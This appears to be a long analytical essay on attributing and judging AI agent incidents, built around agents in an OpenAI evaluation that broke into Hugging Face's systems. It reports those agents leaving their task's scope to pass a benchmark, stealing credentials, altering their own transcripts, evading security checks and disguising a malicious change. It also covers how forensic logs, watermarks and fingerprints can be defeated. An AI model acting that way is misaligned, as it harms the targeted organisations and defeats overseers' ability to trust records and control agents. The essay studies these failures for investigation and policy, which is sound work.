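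The Hugging Face incident shows that agents will alter records even when they are not thinking about investigators. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, had been altered in places. The agents believed that the benchmark's automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's scorer never looked at them. Whether such tampering is evidence of intent is a separate question from how much it damages the record.

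All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but its search also missed some alterations it knew about from other work, including one by the agent that started the main message board. METR cannot rule out that it missed a more careful alteration. It argues that these tests fall far short of undetectable tampering, and that it would have expected to see some attempts in between. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and left their failures where METR could find them.

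Missing material was more common than false material. Most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been resetting, and an unknown number ended early. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates are adequate for charting a day's activity but may not show which of two agents acted first.

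The obvious safeguard is to compare records from different places. In OpenClaw, a command that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript may mean that someone has edited the transcript. Logs from outside the developer are better still, provided that the agents could not reach them. Hugging Face's reconstruction, as Schneier quotes it, drew on agent logs recovered from a rented computing environment belonging to a third company's customer. The agents had broken into that environment and gained full administrative rights to run commands. Hugging Face matched the recovered logs against its own platform records. The reliability of the reconstruction depends largely on that comparison, because the agents could have changed the logs on a machine they controlled.

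### Recording from outside the agents' reach

HANSARD is a design for collecting records that agents cannot alter. It places recorders at five points that an agent has to pass through to act: calling the model, using a tool, sending a message to another agent, writing to memory and delegating work. Sardianos and colleagues call these recorders witnesses. The recorders are ordinary programs, so instructions hidden in the material they record cannot steer them. They sign their entries with keys kept in a protected area of the computer.

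Each recorder stores in every entry a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint calculated from that entry's contents. If someone edits an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The recorder also keeps publishing summary fingerprints to a log that anyone can add to but nobody can rewrite, so replacing the whole chain of entries would also be detectable.

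Fingerprints reveal changes to a record but may not reveal that an event was never recorded. HANSARD therefore numbers the entries at each point consecutively. If entries 41, 42 and 44 arrive, the investigator knows that 43 is missing, although not what it contained. METR had no such numbering. To estimate how much was missing, it picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

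The numbering covers only the routes that are recorded. OpenAI's agents built their message board inside a software repository, so a recorder on the official message route would have shown an unbroken sequence and no messages. A recorder on tool use might have caught the commands the agents used to post. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose that, before a system starts work, operators sign and publish a list of the routes they record and the ones they know they do not. An investigator could then tell whether a piece of evidence had gone missing or nobody had arranged to collect it.

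The design also restricts what investigators may claim, according to the quality of the records:

| Tier | Records available | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from ordinary logs | A hypothesis to investigate |
| E1 | Sealed records with proof that they are unaltered and complete on the routes covered | A description of what the system recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test whether removing an event or agent prevents the harm | A claim about what caused the harm |
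| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent recorders in another organisation's systems | A claim that names the person or organisation for whom the agent acted |

Operators determine the highest available tier before anything goes wrong, and later work cannot raise it. Without sealed records, every finding stays at E0, and E3 requires standing arrangements between organisations. How long records are kept also matters. The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but an undetected intrusion or a lawsuit can last longer. HANSARD keeps the fingerprints for years, even after the operator has deleted the contents, so that a copy of a log that turns up later can still be checked.

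This is a sensible rule for what to build, but it seems too strict for weighing evidence. METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and its report mentions no sealed records, so under HANSARD all its findings would be hypotheses. Yet part of the story had outside confirmation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found during its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The two companies had identified the same credentials from separate records. That would be surprising if OpenAI's records of the theft were false, so a likelihood ratio can give the match some weight, while HANSARD's tiers give it none.

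HANSARD is still a proposal. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system" and report no tests of it. Some of its parts are familiar. For example, website certificates are already recorded in public logs that nobody can rewrite. But nobody has shown that the whole design works on a large group of agents, or that recording all five points is practical at normal operating speed. Sardianos and colleagues consider the largest gap to be how to determine when a replay is valid, and they advise withholding E2 where a provider may have changed a model without notice.

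### Correct answers that the records do not support

Even when records are reliable, findings can be wrong if the reader assumes links that the records don't show. This risk extends to AI, which investigators turn to because there is so much material to read. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its log of the attack. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models it was investigating, and reported that one of its analysis agents had overlooked a large amount of data and another had invented differences between two datasets. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

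In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI readers fill in a missing link, using saved records of AI agents working in a simulated bank. Before each action, the researchers had asked the agent to list the inputs it was relying on, using labels such as "in-3". In one case, an agent opened a bill containing an account number, sent money to that account and cited in-3. Only a table linking labels to records can establish whether in-3 was the bill, as a reader would naturally assume, or some other input.

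The researchers gave 64 such cases to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without the table. The models had to find the earlier records that contained a given value, such as the account number, and then say which of those records the agent had cited. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. In 28 of the cases, the question about citations could not be answered without the table.

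Without the table, Sonnet found every earlier occurrence of the value. However, it declined to name a cited record in only 2 of the 28 cases and made an unsupported assertion in the other 26. When checked against the full record, 22 of those assertions were correct. Luna made 21 unsupported assertions, 12 of them correct. With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21.

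An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown most of this. Across all 64 cases, Sonnet's answers about citations matched the full record 46 times without the table and 49 times with it, but the number of answers that the supplied evidence justified, counting correct refusals, rose from 26 to 49. Asking a second model would not have solved the problem either, because in 11 cases without the table both models made the same unsupported assertion and happened to be right. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels answered or declined correctly in all 64 cases.

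The researchers removed the tables on purpose, so the results do not show how often real logs lack them. The cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. But METR's investigators report similar difficulties with labels. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They also lost track of which agent had written one of the passages of reasoning they describe. Investigators need a preserved link between an agent's name, session and messages to make a finding about that agent, even when its identity seems obvious.

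### How record error limits a likelihood ratio

Doubt about the records limits how large any LR calculated from them can be. Suppose a log entry identifies OpenAI's research model as the sender of a command, and the competing proposition is that a different model sent it. To use invented numbers, the entry is certain to appear if the research model sent the command, and has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing by coincidence if a different model did. The LR is therefore 1,000,000.

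Now suppose that, if a different model sent the command, there is also a 1 per cent chance that the record wrongly points to the research model. An agent might have altered it, or an engineer might have mislabelled the session. The entry can then arise in two ways under the competing proposition:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.010001

LR = 1 / 0.010001 ≈ 100

The LR has lost almost all of its original value. If e is the probability of a record error that points to the research model when a different model was responsible, the LR cannot exceed 1/e. Reducing the probability of a coincidence to one in a billion would leave the LR at about 100, while reducing the probability of a record error to one in a thousand would raise it to about 1,000. Beyond a certain point, it is therefore more useful to check the log than to refine the comparison.

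METR's figure of 7 per cent is the share of transcripts with an alteration somewhere, and the alterations METR found were small tests that did not make one model look like another. The figure is therefore not a value for e, which could be far lower for a randomly chosen entry, or higher for an entry that an agent had a reason to falsify.

Missing entries matter most when an investigator relies on finding nothing. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the log failed to record a command the research model sent, the LR for finding an entry drops only from 100 to 90. With the same 10 per cent loss, and no realistic chance of a false entry, an empty log has a probability of 0.1 if the model sent the command and 1 if it did not. The LR is therefore 0.1, which favours the proposition that the model did not send it by only 10 to 1, however thoroughly someone searches the log.

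A second record can raise the limit on the LR if its errors are independent of the first record's errors. If two such logs each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly pointing to the research model, both would do so once in 10,000 cases, allowing an LR of nearly 10,000. If one log was copied from the other, or the same intruder could have altered both, the limit stays near 100.

Investigators can estimate e by running sessions in which they know which model acted and counting how often the logs identify the wrong one. This takes many trials, because even 300 sessions without an error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that e is below about 1 per cent. The trials would measure accidental errors but could miss deliberate falsification, because an agent may falsify a record only when it has something to gain.

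## Testing whether the output came from a given model

Once the records are secure, the investigator can ask which model produced a particular output or action. Six kinds of evidence can help answer this, listed roughly from strongest to weakest: provider logs that match the victim's logs, account and network records, signed provenance data, watermarks, fingerprints of a model's behaviour, and writing style. This order is a rule of thumb for AI incidents, not established forensic practice, and unreliable logs would change it.

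### What the investigator can reach

An investigator's access limits which tests they can run. The process model *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, August 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. The table applies them to the source question.

| Access | What the investigator has | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and training records | Whether the weights derive from another model's, and whether the model carries a planted mark |
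| Grey-box | Prompts, logs and records of tool use, but no weights | Whether different parties' logs match, and which model the operator had configured |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | Whether the outputs resemble those of a candidate model |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has grey-box access to the model, the model's supplier has white-box access, and the regulator has only black-box access. The regulator may therefore have to study a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the assistant's answers. Nobody yet has a good way to measure how uncertain conclusions from a surrogate are. Outsiders also can't verify which version a provider was running on a given day, so a regulator who queries the service a month later may be testing a different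 model under the same name.

In July 2026, Hugging Face had part of the intruder's log but not its prompts or weights. METR later had transcripts and written reasoning but could not run the research model, and only OpenAI had white-box access.

### Matching logs and accounts

After an agent does harm, the victim and the model's provider each hold only part of the evidence, as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Owns This Agent?*. The victim can see the agent's actions and the accounts and network addresses it used. The provider can see the model's input and output text and which customer's account paid for it, but not what the agent then did in the outside world.

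Joining the two halves can produce very strong evidence. For example, OpenAI's shorter account quotes an agent's reasoning that its command had run on a Hugging Face server at 17:24:54 on 11 July. If Hugging Face's own log shows that command running at that second, coincidence is very unlikely, and the main remaining doubt is whether the records are accurate.

It is hard to find the right session among all those a large provider runs at once. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read. For example, a customer-support message could include a made-up reference number such as RMA-7T4Q19. An authorised body, such as a police force, then asks the provider to search its logs from a narrow period for that string. In tests on real agents, Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with such strings when the operator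 was not trying to avoid it.

An operator can defeat this simple version by putting a program in front of the model that paraphrases everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries made of properties such as a web page's subject, layout and style, which an operator can't strip out without also removing information the agent needs for its task. Fine-tuning the model or changing its version should not affect either kind of canary, because the test depends on what a session received and not on how the model writes.

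Canaries work only while someone can still give the agent text to read. They also require a provider that keeps logs and searches them honestly. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no provider logs.

Account and network records are weaker on their own, because intruders steal accounts and relay their traffic. OpenAI's agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, and attacked from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. The network addresses therefore led to Modal's customer, and the account names led to users who had no part in the attack. Even a genuine account may have access to several models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the question of which agent caused an outcome from that of who authorised it, and account records are more useful for the second.

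### Provenance data and watermarks

Signed provenance data is a record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and who edited it. The signer hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check that the signature belongs to a trusted organisation. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, consider forgery infeasible without the key, although an insider or thief with the key can sign anything.

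The signature is also easy to lose. Screenshots and paraphrases do not carry it. Fine-tuning and version changes do not break it, because it comes from the service and not from the weights. For the same reason, it identifies a version only if the signer recorded one. The commands an agent sends to a server do not normally carry provenance data.

A watermark is a statistical signal in the output itself. In the most common method for text, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word, and nudges the model towards green words. In an invented example where half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, while a watermarked text might contain 140. Ordinary text would reach 140 less than once in ten million times. If a paraphrase replaces three-quarters of the words, the count may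 fall to about 110, which ordinary text reaches about 9 per cent of the time.

There are few ways to word a computer command, so it leaves little room for a watermark. Someone who runs an open-weight model can turn the watermark off. If a provider uses the same key for several versions of a model, including fine-tuned ones, finding the watermark points to the provider but not to a particular version.

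Most measurements of watermark detection concern images, audio and video. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite attacks that cut detection of three leading image watermarks to below 50 per cent. They propose a regulatory standard under which a detector should still find at least 70 per cent of marks after six standard alterations, with one false alarm in 10,000. If a detector just met this standard, finding a mark would give a likelihood ratio (LR) of 0.70 / 0.0001, or 7,000, in favour of the material being marked. Not finding one would give an LR of about 0.30 / 1, or 0.3, which is only weak evidence that the material was never marked.

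Their procedure for courts is harder to defend. It combines several checks into a score between 0 and 1, divides the score by one minus the score, and treats the result as an LR. A score of 0.91 becomes an LR of about 10, which meets their threshold for admitting the evidence. But this calculation gives odds, which would equal an LR only if the score were a posterior probability and the prior odds were even. To get a usable LR, they would have to test how often each score occurs with genuine material and with false material.

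### Fingerprints and writing style

*AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which someone adds deliberately, from fingerprints, which usually come from a model's own parameters or behaviour. Many fingerprinting methods send a suspect model a set of chosen queries and compare its answers with those of a known model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes one, TRAP, that adds a calculated string of characters to a question. The string makes the target model give a predetermined answer, while other models give different or incoherent ones. *SetPrint* (2026) describes a method that rewords queries in the same way for the suspect and known models and compares how their answers change. It outperformed the other tested methods that need only a model's answers and no training, on measures including how many related models it detected with false alarms held to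 1 per cent.

Fingerprints often survive fine-tuning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests a planted fingerprint that spreads a code over many answers, so the code stays readable even if some answers change. Detection stayed at 100 per cent after fine-tuning in every model family and dataset tested. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal patterns associated with refusing a request, which requires access to the weights. This method identified the origins of 76 derivative models with high accuracy, and the patterns survived fine-tuning and merging with other models. However, the patterns were vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. That vulnerability could matter in a case like Hugging Face, where OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals of hacking requests.

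These methods were mostly built to protect intellectual property. A developer who suspects that a rival's service is a modified copy of its model wants the fingerprint to survive modification. But an incident investigator may need to tell the original from the copy, and a fingerprint that survives modification makes that harder.

The queries also have to reach the suspect model, but after an intrusion the investigator usually has only the commands and messages the model left behind. The investigator can query a candidate model, but can't put the same questions to the agent that did the damage unless it is still running. *SetPrint* describes identifying a model from its text alone as an open challenge, even when the investigator can choose the questions.

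An examiner can analyse writing style without querying the model. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews a classifier trained on 32,000 AI-written programs that distinguished closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with over 97 per cent accuracy. If its errors were evenly divided between those two models, a result of GPT-4.1 would have an LR of about 0.97 / 0.03, or 32, against GPT-4o. That figure would not apply to any other model, because a classifier that can only choose between two models will pick one of them even when a third wrote the program.

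Style is also easy to change with a prompt. A model can be told to imitate another writer, and a good imitation can make the comparison fail, just as a cloned voice can pass a speaker comparison. Mikros reports that attribution gets worse across language families and scripts, and that in Japanese a newer OpenAI model wrote more like humans than GPT-4o did, so a profile built on one version may not suit the next. Detectors of AI text also often wrongly flag people writing in English as a second language, which matters if the alternative is a human author.

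### This model, or merely the same model?

Specific-source and common-source questions sound alike but need different calculations. A specific-source question is whether a particular model, M, or some other model produced the disputed output. A common-source question is whether two outputs came from the same model, whichever model that was. Mikros also reviews work in which language models judged whether the same author had written two pieces of code, which is a common-source test. The classifier for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o addresses a specific-source question.

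Common-source tests are useful for linking incidents. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. This happened in a separate research project, and OpenAI has found no evidence that it was linked to the July intrusion. If Hugging Face had noticed both events before it knew about OpenAI, it could have tested whether the same model was behind them. A positive result would have connected the two investigations but would not have identified a suspect.

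Forensic scientists sometimes use the common-source calculation in cases that require the specific-source one. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, compared the two in thousands of simulations. The two calculations agreed only when samples from the known source hardly varied, as with full DNA profiles. Otherwise the common-source LR was sometimes too low but more often too high, and it could favour the suspected source when the specific-source LR counted against it.

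An AI example with Neumann and Ausdemore's simulation settings shows how this can happen. Suppose an analyst scores outputs on some feature of style. The averages of different models are spread around 10, with a variance of 10, and M's average is known to be 9. The disputed output scores 12, and a single reference output from M happens to score 10. The random variation within one model has a variance of 2 for the disputed output and 1 for the reference output. With normal distributions, the results are:

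Specific-source LR = f(12 | M) / f(12 | another model) ≈ 0.030 / 0.097 ≈ 0.3

Common-source LR = f(12 | same model as the output scoring 10) / f(12 | another model) ≈ 0.118 / 0.097 ≈ 1.2

Here f is the probability density of the score. A score of 12 is unusual for M, so the first calculation counts against M by about 3 to 1. The second compares the two outputs with each other and doesn't use M's average. It slightly favours a shared source, because the outputs are only 2 points apart and outputs from two randomly chosen models would typically differ by nearly 5.

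Language models are prone to this problem because they can answer the same question differently each time. The remedy is to run M enough times to learn how its outputs vary. METR could not do this with OpenAI's research model.

### When the alternative is a close relative

Even a correct specific-source calculation depends on which other models might have produced the output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fingerprint test reports a match, and that it does so for 95 per cent of outputs from model M, 60 per cent from a fine-tuned derivative of M, and 1 per cent from an unrelated model.

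If the only alternative is an unrelated model, the LR is 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. If the only alternative is a derivative, it is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so the match hardly helps. If a fifth of the plausible alternatives are derivatives, and all the alternatives are equally likely, the probability of a match under the competing proposition is an average:

(0.2 × 0.60) + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.128

LR = 0.95 / 0.128 ≈ 7.4

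Even if the fingerprint never matched an unrelated model, the LR would rise only to 0.95 / 0.12, or about 7.9. The share of derivatives among the alternatives matters far more. The LR would be about 60 if they made up 1 per cent, and about 3 if they made up half.

A failed match would be more informative. M fails the test 5 per cent of the time, while the mixed group of alternatives fails it 87.2 per cent of the time. The LR is therefore about 0.06, or roughly 17 to 1 against M.

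If a developer advertises the LR of 95 without stating the alternative, most readers will take it to mean more than it does, even though the calculation is correct. It is better to treat the match as evidence that the output came from M or one of its derivatives rather than from an unrelated model, and then look for other evidence to distinguish M from its derivatives.

### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion

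When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew from the pattern of activity that an autonomous agent system was responsible, apparently one built on a security-research tool. The pattern did not identify which model the system used.

The link came from inside OpenAI. After an alert on 19 July, investigators found that agents had stored files in an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included the stolen credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face matched on 20 July. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's repository.

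Multiplying separate LRs for these three matches would overstate the case, because the matches are not fully independent. The agents had found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another intruder could have found them too. The login for the storage account had also been publicly exposed. A stranger who got into that account might have found stolen credentials and material about OpenAI's repository together, and then used them against Hugging Face. OpenAI was suitably cautious about the credentials, saying their match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

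More detailed comparisons could rule out a stranger using copied credentials. Hugging Face linked the agent logs it recovered to submissions in the evaluation and to its own records. METR had transcripts in which agents planned and carried out the attack. A stranger's involvement would not explain why OpenAI's agents had recorded the same actions while taking them.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models": GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. A week later, it identified the pre-release model as the internal research model.

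Separating the models is harder because OpenAI was running several at once. The main evidence is OpenAI's own record of which model it assigned to each run. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts for the message board's address and gave METR 1,074 matching transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the research model and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not rule out a small contribution from other models. But its message tracing indicated that agents in its dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, so any third model's share of that activity was probably small.

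The attack techniques cannot distinguish one model from another, because the agents shared them. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit that had already worked and ran code on a different Hugging Face server, so its commands could look much like the research model's. The third model, active on 19 July, reused earlier agents' signing key and token-forging code, so a token it forged might look like one of theirs.

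The evidence for the source proposition about the first command run on a Hugging Face server is indirect. In its narrative of 11 July, OpenAI attributes that command only to "an agent", which METR identifies as JAN183411. OpenAI attributes the principal chain of compromise to the research model and describes the GPT-5.6 Sol agent as reproducing the exploit later. These statements favour the research model, but the run record for JAN183411 would establish the source more directly.

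In this incident too, a closely related model could realistically have produced the output. OpenAI stopped running derivatives of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed earlier. A fingerprint might match several of these versions, and even OpenAI's list of candidates was at first incomplete.

### The case for requiring better attribution

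GovAI recommends that regulators require more reliable agent attribution. It argues that current rules do not ensure that anyone reports serious AI incidents, investigates them independently or shares the lessons. The public has learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents broke into. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

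The July investigation supports the recommendation. Hugging Face had contained the attack and reconstructed much of it, but had no direct way to find out whose agents were responsible. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve individual cases by combining records and using legal powers. But they worry that each case requires a separate investigation across several organisations, and that agents can cause incidents much faster than these investigations can be completed.

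A legal duty on providers would not cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines. It would need to include a developer's internal tests, since a search limited to customer accounts would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

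## Testing whether the model acted deliberately

A complete run record for JAN183411, the agent that ran the first command on a Hugging Face server, would show which model acted but not why. The intent proposition adds two claims: that the agent entered Hugging Face's systems to get a passing score, and that it represented the entry as something it did not have permission to do. Computer scientists have developed a test for the first claim. Evidence for the second would come more from what the agent wrote and from how it behaves when investigators change the information it is given.

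### A test for what an agent was trying to do

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a simple test. An agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted had the action been unable to affect that outcome. For example, a man plants a bomb to kill Rufus that also endangers Sibella. He intended Rufus's death because he would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect whether Rufus died, but he did not intend Sibella's because he would have planted it even if it had no effect on her.

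*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to machine-learning systems. Its test for intent is whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still want to start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

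In simplified notation, the condition is:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as under π]

U is how good the result is for the agent, and E is the average over everything that might happen. π is what the agent did, and π′ is something it could have done instead. On the right-hand side, the agent chooses π′, but the outcome Y turns out as it would have under π. If the inequality holds, the agent did π in order to get Y. Y must not include anything unnecessary, which keeps side effects out.

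As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a passing score is worth 10 to an ExploitGym agent. Breaking into Hugging Face takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1 and gives the agent a 30 per cent chance of passing, while staying on its assigned target gives it no chance.

Break in: (0.3 × 10) − 1 = 2

Stay on target: 0

Stay on target, but with the same 30 per cent chance of passing: 0.3 × 10 = 3

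Since 3 is more than 2, the agent broke in to get the score. Suppose that Hugging Face would have had to pay for a clean-up whatever the agent did. Staying on target would still be worth 0, so the agent did not intend those costs. But if the agent wanted the scorer's source code only to help it pass, handing over the code would remove its reason to break in, so getting the code was an intended means to the score. Ward and colleagues count every necessary step in a successful plan as intended, so a robot that can fetch coffee only by resisting being switched off intends to resist.

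An agent can also act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but who would keep her money if donating achieved only one of these. The test must then hold all three outcomes fixed together. So if investigators gave an agent the scorer's code and it attacked anyway, they could not conclude that getting the code was not one of its reasons.

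*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adds that an agent can intend only results that it can measure and foresee causing. Freak accidents therefore don't count as intended, and investigators need to know what information the agent had.

### Applying the test to a language model

Nobody can directly observe how much a passing score is worth to a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which the evaluator changes the situation so that the outcome is certain and checks whether the model acts differently.

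They tried this on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that its first answer was meant to get him medical help. In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple".

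A third trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named them, or that it may have recognised the text all along and become more cautious once the word appeared. The extra sentence was meant only to remove the need to teach him, but it also mentioned an explosive. Similarly, in an incident investigation, telling an agent that it has already passed might also suggest to it that somebody is watching.

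Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition when the agent always responds in the best possible way to a change in its situation. They say it is unclear how closely language models meet that condition.

### Four claims that people run together

"The model did it on purpose" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own proposition because evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

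| Claim | Proposition | Competing proposition |
|---|---|---|
| It pursued a goal | The agent entered Hugging Face's systems to find out how the scorer worked. | The agent entered them by accident while downloading public data. |
| It knew the action was out of bounds | The agent represented the entry as forbidden. | The agent represented the entry as a permitted part of its task. |
| It intended the harm | The agent entered partly in order to damage Hugging Face or expose its data. | Any damage or exposure was a side effect that the agent did not seek. |
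| It has a lasting disposition | Agents running this model will break into outside systems whenever that would help with a task. | They do so only in unusual conditions, such as an impossible task and a crowd of other agents doing the same. |

The intent proposition covers only the first two claims. An agent that knowingly broke in to learn about the scorer satisfies it, even if the agent did not want to hurt Hugging Face and would not do the same thing again.

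A single run is poor evidence for the fourth claim. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One of them, an internal research model, stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the runs, so the original stop is weak evidence of good character.

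Anthropic also measured the disposition more directly by simulating one of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

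### The rivals to deliberate action

An investigator who suspects that an agent knowingly went out of bounds should test that against at least four other explanations:

- **Misunderstood scope.** The agent thought that the target was part of its task, or that it was not real.
- **Followed instructions.** An operator or another agent told it to act, and it treated that as permission.
- **Planted instructions.** An outsider hid commands in something the agent read.
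- **An impossible or badly specified task.** The agent found no legitimate solution and concluded that the task must allow other routes.

Claude Opus 4.7, for example, misunderstood the scope of an exercise in one of Anthropic's incidents. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because its systems could be reached from the exercise network and its name was similar to the fictional target's. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope.

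An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for another way to pass, but the agent may still know that the other way is forbidden. According to METR's report, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. The report quotes one agent that reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and then decided to continue. The impossible task explains the agent's motive and is compatible with the claim that it knew the action was out of bounds. The two explanations would conflict only if the agent had taken the impossibility as a sign that the task allowed outside attacks.

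An agent can also follow another agent's instructions while knowing that it is out of bounds, as when it believes that the other agent has no right to give the order. About a quarter of the agents whose motives METR classified had joined the attack at least partly because another agent assigned them to it or because of a division of labour. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted such assignments. METR did not investigate this.

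### What each kind of evidence can separate

| Evidence | What it can help rule out | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Stated awareness that an action is forbidden | Misunderstood scope, and permission inferred from an impossible task | The agent may still have been following someone's instructions. |
| Choice among options | Accident, and instructions that left the agent no choice | An agent that misunderstands its scope also makes choices. |
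| Persistence | Accident or a momentary error | An agent that thinks the target is permitted will also persist. |
| Concealment | Misunderstood scope, if the agent hides from its own operator | Authorised hackers also hide from their targets. |
| Replay with one element changed | Whichever rival depends on that element | The change may affect more than one thing, and the model must be available. |

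METR used AI classifiers on between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. The agents often wrote that they were. METR found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face, or cheating in some other way, was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is strong evidence that this agent did not misunderstand the scope, but weaker evidence about the rest of the 700, because the classifiers covered so few of them.

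According to Ashton, if an agent could have done something less likely to produce a result and chose not to, that suggests it wanted the result. The alternative has to be available when the agent acts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a climber who becomes so upset that he lets go of a rope. They argue that he did not intend to let go, because by then he had no other option, even if he would otherwise have chosen to let go.

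The agents in July had other options and sometimes took them. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another found email credentials and suggested on the message board that it write to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It dropped the idea when a different agent vetoed it as social engineering. A third held a key that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. It refrained from doing either on ethical grounds, but kept using the stolen credentials. These agents could tell more acceptable actions from less acceptable ones and hold back, so it is hard to argue that the attackers had no idea of limits.

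The agents' failure to warn anyone is weaker evidence that they acted deliberately. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some of those agents wrote that they saw no way to report what they had found, so their silence may not have been a choice.

It is easy to overrate persistence as evidence that a model thought its target was off limits. When Hugging Face blocked their connections as automated traffic, agents looked for addresses that would make them look like home users, which rules out an accident. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so one would expect it to keep trying whether or not it thought Hugging Face was a permitted target. The likelihood ratio (LR) for its persistence is therefore close to 1.

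The value of concealment as evidence depends on whom the agent was hiding from. METR found that agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks, but only rarely, and weakly, about evading people. One agent gave a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were routine testing. A security tester with full permission might do the same, so the title doesn't show that the agent thought it lacked permission.

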